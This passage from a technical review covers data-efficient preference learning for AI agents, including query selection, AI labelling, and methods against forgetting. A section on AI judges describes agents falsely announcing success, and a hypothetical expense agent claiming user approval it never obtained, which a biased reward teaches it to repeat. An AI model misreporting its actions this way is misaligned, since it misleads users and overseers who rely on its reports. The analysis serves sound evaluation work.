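Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. After the eight initial labels, each method could ask 60 questions. A program answered them using the task's known reward, with roughly 5% to 15% of the answers wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted preferences on new pairs better than three of the four rival ways of estimating uncertainty. It did about as well as the fourth, a sampling method that took 780 minutes per run, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF.

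The choice of questions contributed little to this result. PreferenceEKF did only slightly better with active selection than with random questions, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). An ensemble of five networks did gain clearly from active selection. With labels from crowd workers, however, active selection did not beat random choice for any of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single Gaussian represents badly. The experiments are good evidence that PreferenceEKF learns quickly from few labels and with little computation, but weak evidence that selecting questions actively helps. The main tests also used a very small network, and Zhou and Biyik consider it unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of a language model.

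### Asking where the order is still open

Information gain measures how much a label reduces any uncertainty about the reward, but sometimes a developer only needs to know which output in each pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, design their score for this narrower goal. Suppose the estimated reward gap on one pair is 3, give or take 2. The gap's size is very uncertain, but the gap is almost certainly positive, so another label would probably not change the ranking. On a second pair, the estimated gap is 0.2, give or take 0.5, so either output could be better.

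The greedy method asks about the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 for the first pair, with a margin of error of 2, and 0.2 for the second, with a margin of error of 0.5. The remaining uncertainty is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the greedy method asks about the second. A method based only on the margin of error would ask about the first.

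The greedy method can need far fewer labels than a width-based method. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1. Zhao and Jun prove that a width-based method needs a number of labels roughly proportional to 100 / 0.1² = 10,000, because it keeps dividing its labels among all the pairs. The greedy method needs a number roughly proportional to 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200.

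They also give a more elaborate algorithm with an "instance-dependent" guarantee. Earlier guarantees described the worst possible pool of pairs, whereas this one depends on the actual pool. Its main term is

ρ* = min over ways of dividing the labels [ max over pairs ( variance of the estimated gap / true gap² ) ]

A pool of near ties needs many more labels than a pool of clear-cut pairs. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit on the number of labels any reliable method needs, and ρ* is within a constant factor of that limit. The constant depends on the largest gap in the pool. The proofs assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features and that the labels follow a known model such as Bradley-Terry. At the end, the algorithm must also collect a fresh label for every question it chose, because its statistical bound does not hold when earlier answers have influenced the choice. This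 roughly doubles the number of labels in its main phase.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on existing human labels from HH-RLHF, with a linear reward model on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 runs, it predicted preferences on new pairs better on average than five alternatives, including random choice. They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two AI judges preferred the greedy method's picks on average, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. The elaborate algorithm also did best in its test, which used synthetic data. Always asking about the pair closest to a tie did much worse there than every other method. The near ties all depended on the same feature, so their labels gave little information about anything else.

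Ordering every pair correctly may be the wrong goal for an agent. At a gap of 0.1, labellers pick the better output only 52.5% of the time, so they barely care which one the agent chooses. A method that aims to order every pair uses many of its labels on such pairs. The developer of the expense agent would rather be sure about supplier payments than about the best wording for a receipt. A natural extension would be to weight each pair by the harm of a wrong choice. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's performance affects the final policy.

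### Creating situations to ask about

A scoring formula can only choose from the candidates it receives. If the recordings of the expense agent contain no payment pages, no formula can select a comparison about payments. New recordings may not help. An agent that has learned to ask before paying will ask in nearly every run, so there may be no run where it pays without asking to use in the comparison.

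CRED creates its own candidate trajectories. It keeps a distribution over the weights of a linear reward, samples a varied set of weights, and computes the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct. It then scores all pairs of these trajectories by information gain. An outer search changes the environment and repeats the process to find the setting that gives the most informative pair. For a delivery robot, the search might turn a stretch of grass into gravel to test whether the user minds gravel. For the expense agent, a similar method could place payments of different sizes in a test copy of the expense program.

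Tung and colleagues tested CRED with 10 simulated users in each of three domains. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying a cup across a cluttered table and 0.906 for street navigation. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions for the spacecraft and within 10 for the cup. A baseline that explored around the best policy for its current reward estimate levelled off at about 0.6. Searching for informative environments also worked better than picking them at random, except in navigation, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive.

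The team then ran a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task. Participants were told what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so that the learned reward could be compared with a true one. On the table task, the median correlation between the two was 0.97 with CRED and 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the navigation task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. The study shows that people can communicate an assigned preference in a few answers, but their own preferences may be less consistent and may depend on features missing from the reward.

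### Labels saved in language models

Language models can write many answers to each prompt in a large pool, so there are many possible comparisons to choose from. Melo and colleagues report that an early attempt to choose them by information gain did no better than random choice, which they attribute to poor uncertainty estimates and redundant batches. Pairs are usually labelled in batches, and the highest-scoring ones are often similar. If a comparison involving a 12-euro payment page scores highest, fifty nearly identical comparisons will score almost as high, but labelling all fifty teaches the model little more than labelling a few.

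The BAL-PM method scores comparisons by their information gain plus a second term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. In tests with existing human labels, it needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on a dataset of Reddit posts and 68% fewer on one of news articles. These figures are for training a model that predicts human choices, and they don't measure how much better a language model trained with that model would behave.

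Other methods choose among answers that the current model has just written. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), for example, the model writes pairs of answers, a selection rule picks a batch of pairs, people label them, and DPO trains the model on the new labels. The cycle then repeats.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in labels. For each prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 answers. A reward model with 100 small output networks predicted the labeller's choice for every pair of answers, and the algorithm chose the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most for the labeller to compare. For the three questions in the table above, the variance would be 0, 0.16 and 0.04, so this rule ranks them in the same order as information gain. The algorithm updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than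 20,000 labels, it matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000.

Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the initial model, so the tenfold reduction in labels reflects both choosing the questions and updating the model along the way. Asghari and colleagues also ran the online version with random pairs and conclude that each change brings a large gain. However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the questions instead of people, and the same model judged the final answers. The team also projects a 1,000-fold reduction at a million labels by extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

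In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active selection directly with random choice. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, changing only how the algorithm chose the pairs. AI judges supplied the labels. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long as with random choice. However, active selection did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with one of the judges, some runs with random pairs collapsed and the average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, whereas the score stayed steady with active selection.

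This result conflicts less with Asghari and colleagues' than it seems to, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. It first picks the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The model already strongly favours one answer in those pairs, so information gain and Zhao and Jun's score would often rank them low. Oh and colleagues' explanation may still apply more widely. They argue that a random sample of fresh answers from a capable model makes a good training set because the answers are already varied and relevant.

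Some exploration methods search for good outputs as well as informative questions. An "optimistic" algorithm treats an uncertain output as if it were as good as the data allow, so the model tries it and learns how good it is. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a new sampling scheme for online RLHF and proves a bound on its regret (the reward lost while learning) that grows only polynomially with the parameters of the theoretical model. Optimism is safer for draft answers than for actions. An optimistic expense agent might try paying suppliers without asking, so this kind of exploration belongs in a test copy of the software.

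### When selection is worth its cost

Active selection is worth the extra computing only if labels are expensive enough. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels on the Reddit data. With that reduction, active selection saves money if the extra computing per question costs less than about half the price of a label (1 / 0.67 − 1 ≈ 0.49).

Selection methods vary widely in how much computation they need. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, active selection raised PreferenceEKF's running time only from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes. CRED needs much more computation because it has to compute new trajectories for every environment it considers. If the expense agent needed 16 new runs of forty clicks for each question, it would perform 640 actions to get one answer. That could still be worthwhile if an accountant has to watch both recordings in full, but probably not if AI-generated labels are good enough.

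A developer can test whether active selection helps by splitting the first few hundred labels between active and random selection, training a reward model on each half, and comparing the two models on separate pairs. These test pairs should be a random sample of the situations the agent will face, because actively chosen pairs overrepresent unusual cases.

### When preferences change

The loop described above assumes that people's preferences stay the same. Suppose rules A and B start out equally likely, and labellers twice prefer the agent to ask before a 12-euro payment. Each answer multiplies the odds of rule A by 9, so it is now 81 times as likely as rule B. The information gain from asking again has dropped from 0.53 bits to 0.03, so the algorithm moves on to other questions. If the company then introduces the 50-euro limit, the algorithm is unlikely to ask about small payments again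 and may never detect the change. Its estimate also becomes harder to reverse as answers accumulate. After ten answers in favour of rule A, it would take ten the other way to restore even odds.

Older tasks can also drop out of the questions because the candidate pool doesn't include them. During an update for the expense program, the pool may contain only recordings of that program, even though the new training can also weaken preferences learned from older tasks.

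Random selection returns to old questions by chance, which can make it more robust when preferences change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose preferences changed partway through the questions. Active selection always beat random selection when preferences were stable and noise-free and fitted the model. It recovered well from small changes but became less effective as the changes grew. After a large change, it could still learn faster than random selection if there were few features or the change came early.

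One remedy is to give older comparisons less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does this in the DPO loss for language models, with a method called NS-DPO. On a dataset in which some preferences changed over time, NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 60%, while methods that assumed fixed preferences fell to about 55%. NS-DPO doesn't choose which comparisons to collect.

Discounting by age also weakens old answers that are still right. If each round of updates multiplies their weight by 0.9, comparisons from ten rounds ago keep about 35% of their original weight. This reduces the influence of the outdated rule about small payments, but also of the evidence that the agent should ask before paying a supplier. The developer of the expense agent needs to discount answers based on whether their rule still applies, which can't be determined from age alone.

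PreferenceEKF uses a gentler form of forgetting, in which its filter adds uncertainty after every answer. Zhou and Biyik mention changing data as one reason for this design. But over 60 questions, the added uncertainty totals less than a tenth of the initial variance, and much larger values stopped the model from learning at all. Their main experiments used fixed rewards, so they don't show whether the filter would adapt if the rule changed.

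Other researchers have modelled how preferences change. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which is about robots, assumes that people switch between several preference "modes", each with its own reward function, and uses comparisons to learn both the rewards and how people switch. People may also change their answers because they are still finding out what they like. New users of the expense agent, for instance, might welcome its questions in the first week and find them annoying by the third. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that ignoring this learning can lead to wrong conclusions about people's preferences, although its experiments used demonstrations instead of comparisons.

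No known study has tested query selection on a multimodal agent under changing preferences. Until one does, a reasonable precaution is to reserve part of each label budget for repeating old questions, whatever their information gain. Suppose the developer asks again about five old pairs that involve the same rule, and labellers follow the current rule 90% of the time. If the rule has reversed, there is about a 99% chance that at least three of the five answers will contradict the old labels. If nothing has changed, the chance is less than 1%. This calculation assumes independent answers and a complete reversal. Detecting a partial change, such as a new spending limit, would take more questions, including some about amounts above and below the limit.

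## Getting more learning from each comparison

Each answer takes a person's time, so the number of answers stays small however well a developer chooses the questions. The developer can learn more from the same answers by starting from a reward model that has already learned related tasks, extending the labels to recordings that nobody has judged, having another AI model do the labelling, or asking people for more than a choice between two outputs. Most of these methods save effort by using information from other sources, which can be wrong.

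### Starting from other tasks

A reward model with random starting weights has to learn what a payment page looks like as well as how the agent should behave on it. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, moved most of this learning to earlier tasks. They used meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. For each earlier task i, with comparisons Dᵢ, their method takes a trial training step from the shared starting weights ψ and measures the loss after that step. It then adjusts ψ to make the sum of these losses small:

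minimise over ψ: Σᵢ L( ψ − α · ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ )

L is the Bradley-Terry loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the size of the trial step. Meta-learning trains the weights so that a few labels are enough to adapt them to the reward for any one of the earlier tasks. Ordinary pretraining would instead minimise L(ψ, Dᵢ) directly, to fit a single reward to all of those tasks.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained a reward model on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and tested it on six new ones. Their baseline was PEBBLE, which learns each task from scratch and had needed 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's labels, the pretrained model led to success rates near 100% on almost all the new tasks. However, a twentieth of 25,000 is still 1,250 labels, and in these tests a program supplied the labels from the true reward. Whenever new labels arrived, the researchers reset the model to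 its pretrained weights and adapted it again to all the labels for the new task, which worked better than continuing from the latest version.

The earlier tasks can also mislead the reward model. When real people gave the labels for closing a door, the pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, although the arm could have pushed the door shut. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the old ones. If every earlier task rewarded the expense agent for asking before spending, its pretrained reward model may need many labels to learn that payments within the new 50-euro limit are exempt.

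In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied meta-learning to the policy instead, and designed their method to tolerate wrong answers. More recent work often trains one general reward model on a large collection of tasks. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,000 scored robot episodes. The models ranked first and fourth among 22 vision-language models (which take in images and text), ahead of much larger ones. For computer use, *SEAgent* (2025) reports that a reward model trained only on runs in the Chrome browser also judged runs in other software well.

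### Extending labels to unlabelled runs

An agent produces far more recordings than people can judge. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the extra recordings through pseudo-labelling, in which the reward model labels new pairs and then trains on those labels. To keep out wrong labels, SURF accepts a pseudo-label only if its predicted probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these thresholds correspond to reward gaps of about 4.6 and 6.9, so SURF adds only pairs with a clear predicted preference.

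SURF also creates extra training examples by cutting a shorter clip out of each recording and keeping the original label. In simulation, it learned to open a window with 400 labels, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500 to reach comparable performance. Both parts of the method helped when the team tested them separately on a walking task. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse, and using seven times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones in each training step made them slightly worse. A program that never made mistakes supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show how well pseudo-labelling works when the initial model has learned from human errors.

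Clips work well for walking because almost every second of a recording shows how good the gait is. In a run of the expense agent, the label may depend on a single click. Suppose that click is the payment, the last of 40 actions, and SURF cuts out a random clip of 30 actions. Only one of the 11 possible clips includes the payment, and the other ten keep a label that depends on an action they leave out.

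Pseudo-labelling can also entrench an outdated preference. A reward model that has learned to favour asking before every payment will be very confident about 12-euro purchases. After the company introduces the 50-euro limit, the model would keep confidently labelling pairs by the old rule. SURF's training steps can include four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, so the old rule could outweigh the new answers. The developer should retrain the reward model on the new rule before using it to label any pairs the rule affects.

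### Letting another model do the labelling

A developer can also get new labels from a separate AI model instead of extending human ones. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is a well-known early example for text. A language model compares pairs of answers according to written principles, and its choices replace human labels about harmlessness. Asghari and colleagues' tenfold reduction in labels also relied on answers from an AI model.

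*RL-VLM-F* (2024) used a vision-language model to compare images of an agent's behaviour. The model receives two images and a description of the goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally. It describes how well each image meets the goal, then picks the better one or reports no clear difference. The pairs with a clear answer are used to train a reward model. On six of seven simulated tasks, training with these labels worked at least as well as training with labels from the true reward. For the three robot-arm tasks, however, the researchers made the arm invisible to keep the vision-language model's comparisons focused on the object.

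The labelling model made most of its mistakes on pairs of similar images. This is a problem when the model is combined with active query selection, which often favours close pairs. A developer who uses both could have people label the close pairs and the model label the clear ones.

Results conflict on whether such models should compare outputs or score them one at a time. In *RL-VLM-F*, asking for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse on every task than asking for a comparison. On the drawer task, the scores were probably mostly zero, and the reward model learned to predict zero everywhere. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ratings make better use of a vision-language model than comparisons do.

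For robots, Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 real episodes with human-checked progress scores from 1 to 5. No model did well across all the tasks. In separate simulations, more accurate reward models led to better policies (a correlation of 0.83), which suggests that developers can learn a lot by testing a reward model on recordings before training with it. When the team trained a real robot, their 8-billion-parameter model gave better results than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 but worse results than human rewards.

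In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for agents that operate computers and phones. They compared the verdicts of 27 AI judges with human verdicts on 1,019 runs of up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The strongest judges did reasonably well on the full set. On 284 hard runs, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time. The average judge was right 52% of the time, barely above chance.

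Most of the judges' errors were accepting runs in which the agent announced success but had failed, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. This is a serious weakness for the expense agent. If it wrote "the user has approved this payment" without having asked, such a judge might well accept the claim.

### Shared bias and random noise

A judge that errs in one direction causes more harm than one that makes the same number of random mistakes. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that describe images, makes a related distinction among the differences between preferred and rejected answers. Some reflect what people want, some are superficial features that happen to accompany it, and some are random variation in wording. Random variation only increases the amount of data needed, but a model can learn the superficial features instead of what people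 want.

Errors in labels work the same way. Suppose one run of the expense agent asks before paying, while another pays and then falsely writes that the user approved. The run that asks has a true reward 1 point higher than the other. People who make only random errors choose it 73% of the time. An AI judge that adds 2 points for a written claim of approval scores the run that asks 1 point lower (1 − 2 = −1) and chooses it only 27% of the time.

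| Labels on this pair | Chance that the majority of people is right | Chance that the majority of the AI judge's labels is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | over 99% | under 1% |

The table assumes independent labels. Adding more labels makes the human majority more likely to be right but the AI majority more likely to be wrong. A reward model trained on enough of the AI judge's labels will learn the true reward plus the 2-point bonus, and a policy trained on that reward will learn to claim approval.

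Overall accuracy can hide such a bias. Suppose 43% of 1,000 runs succeeded, as in OSReward, and a judge wrongly accepts 25% of the failures and wrongly rejects 5% of the successes. Its accuracy is 84%, about the same as we calculated earlier for a typical human labeller from InstructGPT's agreement rate. But of the roughly 551 runs it accepts, 142 (26%) are failures.

People can also share a bias, such as a liking for confident language, and some of the error in AI labels is random and averages out. A vote among several AI judges helps if they make different mistakes, but many of the judges in OSReward tended to be too lenient. A better check is to have people judge a random sample of the runs and to compute the AI judge's error rate separately for successes and failures. With 100 failed runs, an error rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough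 to reveal a serious bias.

### Asking people for richer answers

When people must provide the labels, each label can carry more than one bit of information. Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct the false parts of image descriptions instead of ranking whole answers. The corrected description becomes the preferred output and the original becomes the rejected one. The two differ only in the corrected parts, so the pair shows which parts were wrong.

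The team also changed DPO to give corrected tokens five times the weight of unchanged ones. In an answer with 60 unchanged and 5 corrected tokens, this raises the corrected tokens' share of the total weight from 8% (5/65) to 29% (25/85).

With 1,400 corrected answers, the share of responses containing a false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5% on a test of 146 questions. Half of this improvement came from a public set of questions and answers about images, also used in training, which alone lowered the rate to 65.1%. The public set did not help with false mentions of objects, but the full method reduced their rate from 33.6% to 21.9%. The special weighting contributed little, since ordinary DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5% on the 146-question test, a difference of about three responses.

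In another comparison, 200 corrections reduced false statements about as much as roughly 2,000 rankings from an earlier project. Corrections therefore save labour only if each one takes less than about ten times as long as a ranking. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that corrections cost more to collect and are harder to scale to large, varied datasets. Correcting an agent's actions is also harder than correcting a description. If a labeller replaces a click on "pay" with a question to the user, every later screen in the recording may be wrong, and someone has to run the agent again from that point.

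Graded scores can also get more information from each judgement, up to 2.3 bits on a five-point scale. In simulated robot tasks, Lee and colleagues found that a reward model trained on five levels of progress led to faster learning than one trained only on success or failure. A continuous scale brought no clear further gain, and people find five levels easier to use consistently.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) used graded scores to train language models to solve mathematics problems. For each of 450 problems, the base model wrote eight solutions, each using a different strategy. A judge scored every solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The method, CU-DPO, used these scores to build two sets of pairs, one to teach the model which strategy to choose and one to teach it to carry out a given strategy well. The judge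 was a language model with 7 billion parameters, so the experiment shows what graded AI labels can do but provides little evidence about graded human labels.

The advantage of CU-DPO depended on the amount of data. With a quarter of the second-stage training pairs, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model won 46.8% of held-out comparisons after ordinary DPO and 45.6% after CU-DPO. With all the pairs, it won 56.4% after ordinary DPO and 58.9% after CU-DPO. Two other models showed the same pattern. Simple choices may therefore be safer for a developer with very few labels.

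Mohsin and colleagues also calculate that, with eight solutions, scores are in theory about 24 times as efficient as comparisons of randomly sampled pairs. But eight solutions form only 28 pairs, and a standard sorting method needs at most 17 of them if the comparisons contain no errors. Eight scores would then replace 17 comparisons, a reduction of about half. In practice, the method trained on 5,830 of the 12,600 possible pairs, also a reduction of about half.

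Written rules can save the most labels when people already know what they want. A rule such as "Ask before any payment above 50 euros" replaces many comparisons and states the exact limit. If the limit changes, the developer can edit the rule and have an AI judge relabel the stored recordings. But the judge has to apply the rule correctly. OSReward instructed both human annotators and AI judges to fail an agent that had not obtained or verified its answer through the software, yet the AI judges were still too lenient.

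### When a cue changes its meaning

A reward model trained on few comparisons can give the right answers for the wrong reason. Suppose that in the online shop, every run in which the expense agent asks the user also shows a blue confirmation box, and no other run does. The labels then contain no information about whether people like the question or the box. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two features, and both weights start at zero, training will give them equal weight. With a total reward gap of 3, the model assigns a 95% probability to the right run being preferred, so it appears accurate.

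In the expense program, the same blue box appears whenever the agent submits a form, and questions to the user appear as plain text. A run that asks the user gets 1.5 points for the question, and a run that pays without asking gets 1.5 points for the box, so the predicted preference between them is 50%. More comparisons from the shop would not help, because the question and the box always appear together there.

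*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that when a vision-language model bases rewards on how well an image matches a description, those rewards depend heavily on the wording of the task and on how closely the images resemble the model's training data. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reward models for robots can give contradictory rewards for the same recording when the instruction is paraphrased.

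Yu and colleagues measured a similar effect in image descriptions. Models often mention objects that are common in a type of scene but missing from the picture. For LLaVA-1.5, the error rate for ten objects common in living rooms was 25.2% over all images and 41.8% in images of living rooms. For the model trained on corrections, the rates were 5.5% and 8.0%. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

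One remedy is to collect examples in which the cue appears without the desired behaviour, or vice versa. Lee and colleagues did this automatically by keeping a video of a robot succeeding at a task and changing the instruction so that the video counted as a failure. The reward model can't tell the two examples apart by their appearance and has to compare the video with the instruction. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. Unlike SURF's clips, these shortened videos received new, lower scores. For the expense agent, the developer could pair a recording of a supplier payment with the instruction "prepare this payment but do not send it".

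Other alterations can make the trained model worse. Random cropping can remove an object that the text mentions. When Yu and colleagues randomly cropped their training images, the share of responses with false statements rose from 55.5% to 59.6%. Before altering a recording, the developer should check that the change will leave the reason for the label visible.

### Labels saved and money saved

Papers often report how many human labels a method saves, which can be very different from the saving in total cost. Suppose a developer needs verdicts on 5,000 runs, a person takes 10 minutes per run, and an hour of labelling costs 30 euros. Labelling every run by hand would cost 25,000 euros. If an AI judge costs 1 euro per run and people check only 300 runs, the total is 6,500 euros. This saves 94% of the human labels but 74% of the cost. These prices are invented, but careful labelling of agents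 is slow. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours on their 1,019 runs, or 47 minutes for each run they kept.

Reinforcement learning can require millions of verdicts from an AI judge, which then becomes the main expense. One solution is to train a cheaper model on the judge's labels. Sun and colleagues built two open reward models this way, with a training stage aimed at false claims of success. These models nearly matched the reliable judges at between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the cost. *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) has a vision-language model write a program that computes the reward, which avoids calling the model throughout training.

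| Method | What it needs | What it saves | What it costs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model pretrained on other tasks | Labels or known rewards for related tasks | Labels on the new task | Pretraining and earlier labels | Carries over habits that no longer fit |
| Pseudo-labels and clips | Many unlabelled runs and a fairly good reward model | Labels on clear-cut pairs | Extra reward-model training | Repeats its own mistakes and outdated rules |
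| AI judge | A judge tested against people on similar runs | Most routine human labels | One model call per verdict, plus human checks | Shared bias, such as believing false claims |
| Corrections | Outputs that people can edit | Possibly many rankings | More time per answer, and new runs for agents | Misses faults that the annotator doesn't notice |
| Graded scores | A scale that labellers use consistently | Some comparisons, given enough data | More effort or computing per score | Differences in how labellers use the scale |
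| Written rules | A preference that people can state | Many comparisons about the same rule | Writing and testing the rule | Wrong application, or cases the rule doesn't cover |

For the expense agent, the spending limit is a good candidate for a written rule. An AI judge could check whether the agent attached the right receipts, since mistakes there are easy to fix. The developer would do better to use human labels on payment pages, especially for runs in which the agent claims to have asked. Corrections may be worth the extra time when a run is good apart from one wrong click. The experiments described here did not follow an agent through several rounds of changing preferences, so the developer would have to recheck the AI judge and the pretrained reward model after each change to the rules or software.

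## Protecting old preferences with replay, penalties and projected updates

The simplest way to update a model on new comparisons is to run DPO on them alone, but this can substantially weaken old preferences. Protective methods also use something from earlier rounds, such as a sample of old comparisons, a record of which weights mattered, the old model's behaviour, or the directions of past updates. The choice of method depends first on what the developer would have to store, because privacy rules may forbid keeping recordings but allow keeping a model.

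### Replay

Replay mixes stored comparisons from earlier rounds into the new training data. With DPO, the loss becomes

average over new pairs of −log σ(β·m) + w · average over stored pairs of −log σ(β·m)

where w sets how much the old pairs count. The gradient now includes the old pairs, so training no longer ignores a change that would damage them. Chen and colleagues describe replay as the most direct way to reduce forgetting.

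Replay takes much less computing than retraining on everything. Suppose the expense agent goes through six rounds with equal amounts of data, and training on one round's data takes 1 unit of computing. Training on only the new data each round takes 6 units in total. Retraining on all data so far each round takes 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 units, while training on the new data plus 5% of the data from every earlier round takes 6.75.

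However, a small random sample can miss the most important comparisons. If 60 of 2,000 old comparisons concern supplier payments, a random 5% sample has about a 4% chance of containing none of them, and a 1% sample has a 54% chance. The developer should therefore draw a fixed number of comparisons for each important behaviour. A buffer that discards its oldest entries when full could also lose important comparisons, because the agent learned to ask before spending in its first round. The developer also has to remove outdated comparisons from the buffer.

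The developers of ChatGLM, a deployed chatbot, used a form of replay with written answers instead of comparisons. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot lost some specific abilities during RLHF. It produced invalid JSON (a structured data format that other programs read) and called itself "an AI assistant" when it should have given its name. The developers added a supervised loss on a small number of human-written answers for such tasks, on top of the usual KL penalty. They recommend this from experience, but their published tests don't isolate its effect.

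### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during the new training. Before the update, the developer estimates how much each weight matters to the old task. The new training then minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05λ to the penalty if its Fᵢ is 10 but only 0.0005λ if its Fᵢ is 0.1, so training mostly changes the weights that mattered little to the old task. For an adapter with 84 million weights, the developer has to store about 168 million numbers, the old value and Fisher information of each weight.

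EWC treats each weight's importance as independent of the others and as constant however far the weight moves. The second assumption fits preferences poorly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each compared pair contributes to Fᵢ in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right choice. This factor is 0.25 when the margin (times β) is 0, but 0.007 when it is 5. A preference that the model predicts with high confidence therefore adds little to the estimated importance of the weights behind it. Its larger margin makes it harder to remove, but a large update could still remove it with little penalty.

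A related weight penalty has helped a reward model retain old preferences. *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) trained the model on human comparisons of summaries, first for posts about relationships and then for posts on other topics. Its accuracy on relationship posts was 74.4% after the first stage. The second stage reduced it to 69.7% without protection and to 72.0% with memory aware synapses, which penalizes changes to weights that strongly affect the model's output. The penalty roughly halved the drop and lowered accuracy on the new topics by only 0.1 points. For the expense agent, a developer could use such a penalty to help keep the reward model accurate on old payment pages after deleting the recordings.

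### Constraints on behaviour and on gradients

A weight can change a lot without affecting what a model does, and a small change can matter a great deal. Some methods therefore constrain the outputs instead, by adding a penalty such as

λ · average over old prompts of KL(π_old ‖ π)

where π_old is the model before the update. This requires old prompts, or similar ones that the developer writes, but no labels. Dark experience replay (DER), which researchers have also used to preserve refusals, stores the old model's output scores with each example and trains the new model to reproduce them. For multimodal models, *φ-DPO* (2026) uses DPO itself as the constraint, with well-remembered outputs as the preferred answers and forgotten ones as the rejected answers.

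The choice of prompts matters more than the form of the penalty. Some researchers think reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own outputs, naturally resists forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that it still caused catastrophic forgetting on a sequence of reasoning tasks with images. The usual KL penalty covers only the current task's prompts, so their alternative penalises changes in behaviour on earlier tasks, without replaying old data. It reduced forgetting at three model sizes, but the result may not carry over from reasoning tasks to preferences.

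Gradient episodic memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, checks each training step before taking it. It computes the gradient g_old on stored examples and compares it with the new gradient g. If g · g_old is negative, the step would raise the old loss. With one old task, GEM then replaces g by

g − ( g · g_old / ‖g_old‖² ) · g_old

which removes exactly the part that opposes the old task. For example, with g_old = (1, 0) and g = (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected gradient is (0, 0.8). The old loss then stays the same for a very small step, though not necessarily over many steps. In the runs of Bhandari and colleagues, the old and new gradients were already nearly at right angles, so a correction of this kind would have had little to remove.

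### COPR: fixed targets for old answers

Replaying old pairs under DPO keeps widening their margins, whereas COPR sets a target that the model can reach. COPR works in four steps on ranked lists of answers to the same prompt.

1. Convert the ranking into rewards. In the 2024 preprint, the answer in position j of J, counting from the worst, receives (2j − J − 1)/J.
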